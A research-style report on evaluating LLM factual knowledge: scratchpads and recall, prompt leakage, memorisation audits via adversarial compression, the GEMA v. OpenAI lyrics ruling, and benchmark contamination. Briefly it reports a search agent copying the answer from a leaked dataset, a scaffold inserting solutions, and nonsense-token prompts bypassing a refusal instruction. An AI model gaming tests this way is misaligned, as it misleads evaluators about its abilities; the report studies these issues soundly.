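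Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model's intermediate activations favour. When the model had to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both numbers appeared in the activations at the filler positions, and their sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. They also copied the activations at the filler positions from one run into another whose question had the same number to add but a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases, so the model was using what it had computed at the filler positions.

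A model can use extra computation for both recall and inference, so extra computation is not really an alternative to either. The filler control shows how much a scratchpad can achieve without its words, but not whether the model used the extra steps to find a fact or to combine several.

### Giving back only the recalled facts

Filler helped less than real reasoning, so the content of the scratchpad must also contribute something. Gekhman and colleagues read some scratchpads and found few logical derivations. Most contained candidate answers, search plans or related facts. The researchers suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall, and called this factual priming.

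To test it, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the factual statements from each scratchpad, and Gemini-2.5-Flash delete those that only repeated the question. To keep the test from measuring copying, Gemini-2.5-Pro also deleted every statement that linked the answer to the question, once for the correct answer and again for the answer the model had given. Other mentions of the answer stayed in. A stricter version deleted every statement that mentioned the answer.

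The researchers then turned reasoning off and had the model answer again with the remaining facts in its prompt. As a control, they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, which repeated a sentence stating that the context held no factual information. The model did considerably better with the facts than with the filler, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. It did better still when the researchers turned reasoning on and replaced the scratchpad with the facts. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text. Under the stricter filter, the facts helped less, but the model still did clearly better with them than with the filler.

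In one example, Gemini was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It still answered correctly when the filter removed the statement naming the tenth king and it received only the rest of the list. When it received filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The other names evidently helped, but they may have done so either by showing the model where it was in a memorised list or by ruling out nine candidates. A model that has already found an answer may also write related facts that point to the answer without naming it, and even the stricter filter would leave these in.

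A scratchpad can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from the scratchpads, and excluded scratchpads with no facts or with facts Gemini could not judge. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of scratchpads whose facts were all true led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

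Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared scratchpads written for the same question. False facts still went with lower accuracy, but the difference was much smaller. When they plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where equal accuracy would give a slope of 1. Random error in the accuracies would also lower the slopes, so the real effect may be smaller than it looks. The researchers also did not insert false facts themselves, so an invented fact may have caused the wrong answer or may just be a sign that the attempt was already going badly.

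Selecting only scratchpads that contained facts, all of them true, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. An evaluator should not report such a score as closed-book, because the web search would help determine which answer is scored.

Reasoning can also spoil answers that a model would otherwise get right. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning corrected the answer on 12.32% of questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 5.38%. An average gain can therefore hide facts that the model gets right only with reasoning off.

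### Checking first whether the fact is there

Gekhman and colleagues did not establish beforehand which facts their models had stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to do so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, whose title refers to two reasons a model may get a question wrong: it has not stored the fact, or it has stored the fact but cannot recall it.

Their definitions start from a grade for each question. If a model gives c correct and i incorrect responses to question q, then

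g(q) = c ÷ (c + i)

A model encodes a fact f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one question q in a set E_f. These questions recreate the conditions under which the fact probably appeared in training. E_f contains two tasks. In one, the model completes a cut-off Wikipedia article, as described earlier. In the other, it reads the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. Reasoning is always off for both tasks to make the model less likely to infer the answer.

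A model knows f if g(q) > 0.5 for every question in a second set, Q_f. This set has two wordings of a direct question, which asks for the item that comes later in the source text, and two of a reverse question, which asks for the earlier item. For example, a direct question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the answer is Bobby Paterson. The reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

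Combining these tests gives each fact one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The last profile is named after an assumed explanation. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode some of these facts even though their two tasks did not detect it. They left out facts that a model knew without reasoning but did not appear to encode, which made up less than 0.5% of cases.

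The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: two for encoding, four for knowledge, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and marked the answers. Its marks matched GPT-5's in 98.2% of the cases compared.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts, and with reasoning they still failed to recall 11–12%. In the smaller Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the larger model encoded more facts that it could not recall.

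Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one test, but it must pass four to count as knowing it. A model that answers three of the four correctly still counts as not knowing the fact, although a user might well get the right answer from it. The 25–33% therefore measures how often recall is unreliable, which is less serious than being unable to answer.

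Differences between groups of facts are more informative, because the same definitions apply to each group. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but 63.3% of the rare ones. Reverse questions were harder for nearly all models, except when the models could choose from a list of options. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, adding 20.1 percentage points for Gemini-3-Pro's rare facts and 11.3 for its popular ones.

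### Separating recall from inference and luck

Calderon and colleagues tested whether a scratchpad helps a model recall facts or infer them by comparing facts the model encodes with facts it does not. A scratchpad that aids recall should help only with encoded facts, while one that lets the model infer answers from other facts should also help with facts it does not encode. In models trained to reason, a scratchpad recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that it did not encode.

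This favours recall, but the comparison has a flaw. The model may already pass three of the four knowledge tests on an encoded fact and need little help to pass the fourth, whereas it is probably further from passing on a fact it doesn't encode. Encoded facts are also likely to come from subjects about which the model has stored more information, giving it more material for inference, as Calderon and colleagues partly concede. Frontier models also failed to encode only about 40 to 110 facts each, a small sample. A fairer comparison would match encoded and non-encoded facts by how often the model got them right without reasoning.

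A model can often answer a question about a single fact by inference, even though the question doesn't require it. Calderon and colleagues themselves describe how a model could infer the Boardwalk gig from other facts about the band and the club.

More varied answers make it more likely that at least one of eight is right, but they do not make a model right nearly every time. To test for luck, the researchers estimated the share of questions each model would answer correctly in at least a given fraction of its attempts, and raised that fraction step by step. Reasoning helped the Gemini and GPT-5 models even when they had to be right almost every time. Three of the Gemma3 models had no special training in reasoning and were only told to think step by step. The scratchpad improved their chance of giving at least one correct answer but made them less consistent, so some of Gemma's gains may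 be luck.

A model can also make the same lucky guess every time, for example by always naming the most famous Manchester band. The reverse questions protect against this, because guessing "Oasis" when asked about a club does not help the model name the club where Oasis first played.

In multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can estimate the amount of luck. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a simple model in which the test-taker knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing right, overall accuracy is

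a = K + (1 − K)c

With four options and 70% accuracy, K is 60%, and one correct answer in seven is a lucky guess. Open questions have no fixed chance c of a lucky guess, and reasoning may raise that chance by narrowing the candidates. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* found signs of this after training GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with a reward for correct answers. The model's accuracy on the trivia test rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its scratchpads did not look consistently better, and sometimes the model seemed only to guess more accurately after brief reasoning.

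| Explanation | Control that isolates it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Test for encoding first, then compare the gains from reasoning | Encoded facts may be easier to recover for other reasons |
| Inference | Look for gains on facts the model does not encode | The encoding test may have missed some stored facts |
| Extra computation | Compare long filler with a single phrase | Whether the model uses the extra steps to recall or to infer |
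| Luck | Require correct answers in nearly all attempts and in both directions | Educated guesses that work in both directions |

For models trained to reason, the overall evidence suggests that scratchpads help with simple factual questions mainly by aiding recall. It does not show that any particular answer was recalled.

### Questions that need more than one fact

The scratchpad serves a different purpose when a question combines facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning off. One question was "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", which requires two facts. Each model was tested only on questions whose steps it could answer separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the three models with detailed results, answered only 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

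The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers gave the people and things invented names, so the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains of facts. Again without a scratchpad, all three models answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions correctly. At six steps, even the best model answered only 29% correctly.

The scores from memory may be slightly too high, because a model can sometimes skip a step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near that country's. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.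 Detkov and colleagues used a similar but weaker safeguard, removing chains in which non-neighbouring items had a direct link in Wikidata, the database they took their facts from.

Invented facts offer stronger protection because a model can know only what the researchers teach it about them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) similarly reports that a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

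*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests why a scratchpad may help a model use facts it already stores. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 works whose authors the model could name. The logit lens ranked the author among the ten most likely tokens for 78% of works at the end of a phrase such as "*Jane Eyre* was written by", but for at most 0.1% in the middle of a question about "the person who wrote *Jane Eyre*". The model seems to store the author in a form it can output next but can't use partway through a question. Inserting the missing activations at that point raised accuracy on two-step questions from 27% to 39%.

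A scratchpad avoids the problem by letting the model write the author's name first and then answer a simple question about that person. The theoretical analysis in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that writing out the intermediate steps reduces the capacity needed for a multi-step question to that needed for one step. So when a model fails a two-step question without a scratchpad, an evaluator should not conclude that either fact is missing. When it succeeds with a scratchpad, it has probably stored both facts, but it may not have stored the answer as a separate fact.

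### When the model reads its own notes

Once a model has written a fact in its scratchpad, the fact affects the answer much as a supplied one would. Someone who holds the weights-only view can therefore object that evaluators have no good reason to allow scratchpads while withholding documents. Experiments support the premise of this objection. Gekhman and colleagues moved facts from the scratchpad into the prompt and kept most of the benefit, and Detkov and colleagues showed how much better models combine facts when they can read them.

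Someone who holds the output view can reply that a closed-book test is meant to measure what the weights contain, so where a fact came from matters more than how the model uses it. This defence holds only if the model wrote the scratchpad itself, during that run and without outside material. An evaluator who pastes in notes from a larger model has supplied the facts in those notes.

The objection is stronger when the scratchpad states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct working for maths problems, followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Gekhman and colleagues therefore had good reason to filter out statements that revealed the answer.

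Larger models may resist false facts less well than false sums. In Garcia's test, the correct working was on the page, and a model could use it to reject the wrong answer. A model that has written a false date in its scratchpad can check it only against its own memory. The scratchpad also may not show which facts the model relied on, a problem this report discusses later, along with the model's own account of its sources.

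### What would settle the remaining doubts

Gekhman and colleagues compared lists of related facts with meaningless filler, but did not test true, unrelated facts of the same length. If those helped almost as much as related facts, the benefit would come from reading factual text in general rather than from facts that lead towards the answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical scratchpads would show whether invented facts cause wrong answers or only accompany them. Most of their controls ran on a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they need repeating on newer ones.

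Separating recall from inference requires knowing what a model read in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On multiple-choice questions, the 32-billion-parameter version was right 80–83% of the time about material in that text, and about 44% of the time about events after the model's release. The second figure is probably too low for such events in general, because the researchers removed every question that any of their models had answered correctly in an earlier open-ended test. When asked to judge their own answers about the later events, the models did no better than chance, and prompting them to reason raised their confidence without improving their judgments. This is consistent with the idea that a scratchpad adds little when the weights hold nothing relevant.

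An experiment on such a model could sort facts into those the training text states, those it only implies, and those it neither states nor implies. The model would then answer a question about each fact with reasoning off, with filler, and with reasoning on. Gains on facts that the text states but that nothing else in it implies would have to come from recall or luck, and gains on facts it only implies would have to come from inference or luck. Gains on the remaining facts would show how much luck to subtract from both. Sorting the facts would take a lot of work. Ye and colleagues searched the text for exact names, which shows that it mentions a person but not that it states the particular fact.

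Researchers could train a model on arbitrary invented facts and test whether a scratchpad helps the model recall them. This would rule out inference, because the model could not work out arbitrary facts from other knowledge. However, models' difficulty combining two invented facts suggests that facts added late in training may behave differently from those learned earlier. For the leading closed models, only the developers can search the training text, so outside evaluators have to rely on behavioural tests such as WikiProfile.

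## How much of the answer does the prompt supply?

Even in a closed-book test, the prompt contains a question and often worked examples or answer options. All of these narrow the range of plausible answers, so a correct answer may depend on both the prompt and the model's weights. Evaluators can estimate the prompt's contribution by giving the same prompt to a model that could not have stored the fact, or by asking about something no model could have stored. Any correct answers under those conditions come from the prompt or from guessing.

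### The wording of the question

Much of the early evidence comes from LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues built. One of its templates reads "[person] has the position of ____". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested what happened when the blank came after "a" instead. The model they used, BERT, answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time, up from 9.5%. "Bishop" was the right answer to 27.3% of the questions, and accuracy doubled, from 8.0% to 16.1%, even though BERT had learned nothing new about anyone's career.

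Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how far BERT relied on a few frequent answers to each type of question. In LAMA, the five most common correct answers to each type cover 48% of the questions on average. They built a second set with the same question types, in which every answer to a given type was equally common, so the top five covered under 8%. BERT still gave its own five most frequent answers for each type to 52% of the questions, compared with 58% in LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Part of that fall may reflect real gaps in knowledge, since a set with equally common answers includes more obscure places and people.

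In their next control, which is harder to explain away, they also hid the subject, so that BERT's input was only "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the question types, the answers it favoured correlated above 0.6 with those it gave when the subject was included. An evaluator can run a similar test on a modern model by asking which famous band played its first gig at an invented club. If the model often answers "Oasis", its answer to the real Boardwalk question is weaker evidence of recall.

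The subject's name can be a clue. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT predicted that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome. In tests of reasoning, names cause a different problem, because they let a model recall an outcome it was supposed to work out. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined this problem using a life-science benchmark about which drug programmes advanced. The researchers withheld the evidence file and asked for a prediction, then asked separately for the recorded outcome, with "unknown" allowed. On the 238 cases with a definite answer to the second question, the predictions were 84.9% correct and the recalled outcomes 83.6%, and the two agreed 93.7% of the time. The number of programmes recalled also tended to rise with the number in the source database, which is hard to explain by biological reasoning alone.

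### Prompts tuned on similar facts

Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound, so other researchers looked for wordings that would raise it. They used automatic searches that adjusted a prompt until it worked well on a training set of similar facts. Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt, which adjusts the numerical vectors that BERT receives in place of words. They tuned one prompt for each type of question, using 800 facts for training and 200 for checking. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

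The training facts follow patterns that help predict the test answers, even though none of those facts were in the test. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and some names contain the answer, as "Chevrolet Impala" does when the question is who makes the car. A simple classifier that learned which words in a name go with which answers got 24.6% of LAMA right without a language model.

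Zhong and colleagues tested whether tuned prompts exploit these patterns by replacing all of BERT's weights with random numbers and tuning a prompt for the resulting network, which contained no learned facts. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 19.9% of answers right with the random network and 50.8% with the trained one. Nearly all the random network's correct answers were the most common answer to that type of question, which the tuned prompt had in effect stored.

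Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not measure BERT's knowledge, because that knowledge may include many of the facts that the random network got right by guessing. The control can also miss leakage from the prompt. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for prompts made of ordinary tokens, got no correct answers from the random network, but with the trained BERT it had found prompts for six question types that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

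Zhong and colleagues therefore also split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.4 on the hard facts, and OptiPrompt's from 17.5 to 8.7. Tuning brought out some facts that the handwritten prompts missed, but far fewer than the headline scores suggest. Even the hard facts may follow patterns that the three models failed to find.

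A prompt can raise accuracy even when its wording doesn't match the question being tested. Cao and colleagues describe a prompt search that replaced "used to work in" with "was born in" for questions about where people had worked. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 40.3% because the places BERT associates with births happened to match the answers better.

Both studies tested models that fill in blanks rather than write replies and have at most a few hundred million parameters, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Wording remained a concern in later work. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) lists several studies in which models answered inconsistently when researchers rephrased or negated a statement. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested newer models as well, with many wordings for each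 fact, and found that they hold more knowledge than the best single wording reveals. It also found that training models to follow instructions made their recall of facts worse. Testing with a single wording can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's knowledge. Evaluators can reduce both errors by choosing several wordings in advance and reporting all the results, not just the best.

A network with random weights is a poor control for a chat model because it cannot follow simple instructions. The models trained on anonymised text in *Knowledgeless Language Models* are better controls, since they can process a prompt but have learned few facts. One of them scored very low on LAMA, which suggests that the wording of handwritten prompts alone reveals little about the answer. But such a model may not have learned which answers are common either, so it would miss some answers that an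 ordinary model could guess.

### Worked examples and answer options

Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the real one. Cao and colleagues gave BERT ten of these at a time, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", and made sure that none contained the answer to the real one. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%.

They then looked at the right answer's rank among candidates of the same type, such as other cities. It rose in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and stayed the same in 35%, which is close to chance. The examples had taught BERT to answer with a city but had not helped it choose the right one. This is fairly reassuring for evaluators, because without examples a model that knows a fact but misunderstands what kind of answer to give would lose credit unfairly. Examples can reveal more if they share something beyond the type of answer, as five Manchester bands would before the Boardwalk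 question. Current models are much better than BERT at picking up such patterns, so the result needs repeating on them.

Answer options supply more than examples do, because one of them is correct. The correction for guessing described earlier assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, but often it can do better. Suppose that the options for the Boardwalk question are Oasis, the Stone Roses, ABBA and Nirvana. A model that knows only that the club was in Manchester can rule out two of them and will guess right half the time. If it can do this on every question it does not know, and scores 70% overall, then

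0.70 = K + (1 − K) × 0.5

and K, the share it really knows, is 40% instead of the 60% that random guessing would imply. An evaluator can look for giveaways by showing the options without the question. If the model still does clearly better than one in four, the options themselves are pointing to the answer.

### Passages that imply the answer

Some evaluators supply a passage and delete the answer from it so that the model cannot copy it. Cao and colleagues tested whether this is enough. For each LAMA question, they gave BERT the first paragraph of a retrieved document. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% when it did not.

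They then masked the answer wherever it appeared. Accuracy over the whole test was 35.7%, compared with 30.4% with no paragraph and 41.4% with the paragraph intact, so masking removed only about half of the benefit. To find out why, they checked whether BERT could restore the missing word from the rest of the paragraph. When it could, the masked paragraph raised accuracy on the original question from 39.6% to 60.8%, compared with a rise from 28.8% to 35.8% when it could not. They call it implicit leakage when the word can be restored. For example, a page about the Boardwalk's most famous band leaks the answer this way if it omits the name "Oasis" but mentions the Gallagher brothers.

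The test for leakage is imperfect because BERT may have restored the missing word from memory. Even without a paragraph, it did better on those questions, which fits that explanation. Some of what looks like leakage could therefore be recall that the paragraph made easier. A researcher could separate the two by asking a model without the relevant knowledge to restore the word, or by replacing the people and places with invented ones. Whether the paragraph leaks the answer or aids recall, deleting the answer from it does not make the test closed-book again.

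### When an auditor has to type part of the text

Audits of memorisation test whether a model can reproduce a text from its training data word for word. The auditor usually types the beginning and checks whether the model continues correctly, much as Calderon and colleagues primed models with the opening of an article. A developer can defeat this check by training or instructing the model not to continue. If the auditor may use any prompt, the test becomes meaningless, because the prompt could contain the whole text and an instruction to repeat it.

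Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose to allow any prompt but to take its length into account. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| ÷ |x*|

where y is the text, x* is the shortest prompt that makes model M output exactly y, and the bars stand for length in tokens. The model picks its most likely token at every step, which removes luck from sampling. If 10 tokens are enough to elicit a 50-token passage, the ratio is 50 ÷ 10 = 5. If the shortest prompt has 60 tokens, the ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. In the simplest version of the test, a ratio above 1 counts as memorisation, on the reasoning that a short prompt has little room for the passage, so most of it must come from the weights.

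A computer search finds the prompts, so they are usually nonsense. The search starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target text more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The search may overlook a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one. A measured ratio of 5 is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a ratio of 0.83 does not prove that the model has forgotten the passage.

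One objection is that predictable text compresses well even if it wasn't in the model's training data. A model prompted to count from 1 to 1,000 can produce a page of numbers it wasn't trained on, which gives a very high ratio. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept this example and set such texts aside, since their main concern is creative work. But the problem extends beyond counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, and one of them might happen to make a model produce a conventional sentence that wasn't in its training data.

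An auditor can raise the threshold for predictable text, for example to the compression ratio achieved by an ordinary compression program or by another language model known not to have been trained on the text. If that other model can compress a 50-token passage by a factor of 6, a ratio of 5 no longer counts as memorisation.

Their other answer is an experiment in which they ran the search on 100 random strings of tokens and on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text in either group, so ordinary news prose, at least, does not compress just because it is fluent. By contrast, one model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations by this measure.

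This does not settle whether a model has memorised formulaic text. One Wikipedia sentence that counted as memorised was "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Many articles about buildings open in almost the same way, so a better control would be the same sentence about an invented building. The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters. Current models predict unseen text much better, so an auditor should repeat the controls on the model under test.

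The ratio is especially useful when a model appears to have forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused requests for them. Adding a few nonsense tokens to the requests made it give the quotations, and the number of tokens needed was nearly the same with the instruction as without it. In another experiment, they taught a small model facts about invented authors and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. After 16 unlearning steps, the model could not complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them. Counting the prompt's tokens also partly addresses Feng and colleagues' concern about tests of unlearning, because it limits how much information a tester can inject without lowering the score.

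### Song lyrics before a Munich court

In November 2025, a court had to decide whether an output came from a model's weights or from the prompt. GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the prompts in detail. GEMA's lawyers asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and then requested the chorus or particular verses. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o, in which they had switched off web search. The judgment records that no online search took place in any of the chats.

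OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The lawyers had tried their prompts several times and set up the custom versions as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly. To show that a user can make a model produce almost anything, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks. One asked for another word for "without breath", and another asked for 6 times 6. The combined answers formed two lines from the song "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad".

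The court accepted that users can provoke outputs but found that GEMA had not done so. GEMA's questions were very simple and very different from the riddle. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the court ruled out a coincidental match between the outputs and the lyrics because the texts were long and complex. It concluded that the models had memorised all nine.

This reasoning resembles the compression ratio. OpenAI's riddle used well over 100 words to obtain 13, while GEMA's questions contained only a title and a request. The expert role may have made the model more willing to answer, but it supplied none of the lyrics. The ratio would need changes to work here, because it requires an exact match and the chatbot had altered the lyrics. The argument from length is also weaker for short extracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds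 Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025), the court found an infringement in one output that reproduced just 15 words, two more than the riddle obtained. For extracts of that size, an auditor would need to report how many attempts it took to obtain them.

The judgment is not final. By June 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

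### Solutions in a coding agent's prompt

GEMA's lawyers wrote their own prompts and could show the court what was in them, but when a scaffold assembles the prompt, the people who read the score may not know what it contains. HAL, a set of leaderboards for AI agents hosted by Princeton University, includes a test of 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. The project *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* found that one scaffold on this leaderboard had inserted full solutions into the prompts for 107 of the problems. This was probably the scaffold HAL lists as *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, which accounts for 12 of the leaderboard's 13 runs.

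The top run on the *USACO* leaderboard, GPT-5 with that scaffold, scored 69.71%, or 214 problems solved. If the run had solutions for 107 problems and got all of those right, it solved 107 of the other 200, or 53.5%. If it failed some of the problems it had solutions for, it solved more than 53.5% of the other 200. The uncertainty is greater for weaker models. DeepSeek V3 solved 120 problems, so if its prompts included the same 107 solutions, it solved between 13 and 120 of the other 200.

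HAL marks both runs as verified, meaning its team reproduced the results. Running the same scaffold again would insert the same solutions, so reproducing a score does not detect this kind of leak. In May 2026 the leaderboard still had no notice about the leak. HAL offers the transcripts for download, and an evaluator who has the reference solutions can search the prompts for them before publishing a score.

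## Can outside material be kept out of a test?

When an agent searches the web, its own actions determine much of what enters its context. Suppose an evaluator publishes a set of music questions, including the one about the Boardwalk, and someone copies the questions and answers to a public website. An agent taking the test then searches for the Boardwalk question. The wording is so specific that the copy appears near the top of the results, along with the answer, "Oasis".

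An encyclopedia article about the club would also have given the agent the answer, but a search test measures the ability to find such articles. Search-time contamination depends on whether a page derives from the test, so evaluators need to know a page's source as well as its content.

### Copies of tests on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. They ran three Perplexity search agents on the tests SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the test's name.

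By this measure, contamination affected about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. The summary figure of about 3% for all three tests is therefore too high for SimpleQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in a copied dataset and chose the dataset's.

On HLE, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This drop is much better evidence than the first comparison because the questions were the same both times. Blocking Hugging Face also revealed an effect for Deep Research on GPQA, where the model had scored no higher on contaminated questions.

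If the drop on HLE was 15 percentage points, contamination added about half a point to the whole score, since it affected only 3.4% of questions. Half a point could still decide a close ranking, but it is small compared with the benefit of search, which roughly tripled Deep Research's score on HLE.

The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only obvious file names on one website. When the researchers limited searches to pages dated before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Copies and discussions of the tests on other sites could explain this, but the filter may also have removed legitimate sources. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in these experiments, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews, a protection that better tools would remove.

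### Three grades of leakage

A page that mentions a test is less of a problem than one that contains the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate three grades:

| Grade | What the search returns | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | An address linked to the test or to a site that hosts tests | Match the address against a list of patterns |
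| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Measure the overlap between the page and the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its correct answer | Ask another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge the page |

The overlap is the length of the longest run of text that the page and the question share, divided by the length of the question. The judging model is instructed to count only long verbatim passages of the question with the correct answer attached. A practice question about a patient of a different age does not count, and neither does a medical guideline from which a reader could work out the answer.

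On part of a test called Medbullets, the judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks that human annotators had identified (its recall), and everything it flagged was a real leak (100% precision). This recall is a rough estimate, because the judge detected only ten answer leaks in the entire test. On MedQA, the judge's precision was about 95%, and the researchers did not measure recall.

The address patterns are much cruder. They include all of GitHub, a site that hosts software, and the words "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could match. Wang and colleagues treat a match as a sign that the agent has started searching for the test itself, but a search engine can return such an address in response to an ordinary medical question.

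The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and page visits the researchers could inspect. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

| Test | Questions | Questions with an answer leak | Score, search off | Score, search on | Search on, no flagged address | Search on, flagged address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
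| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
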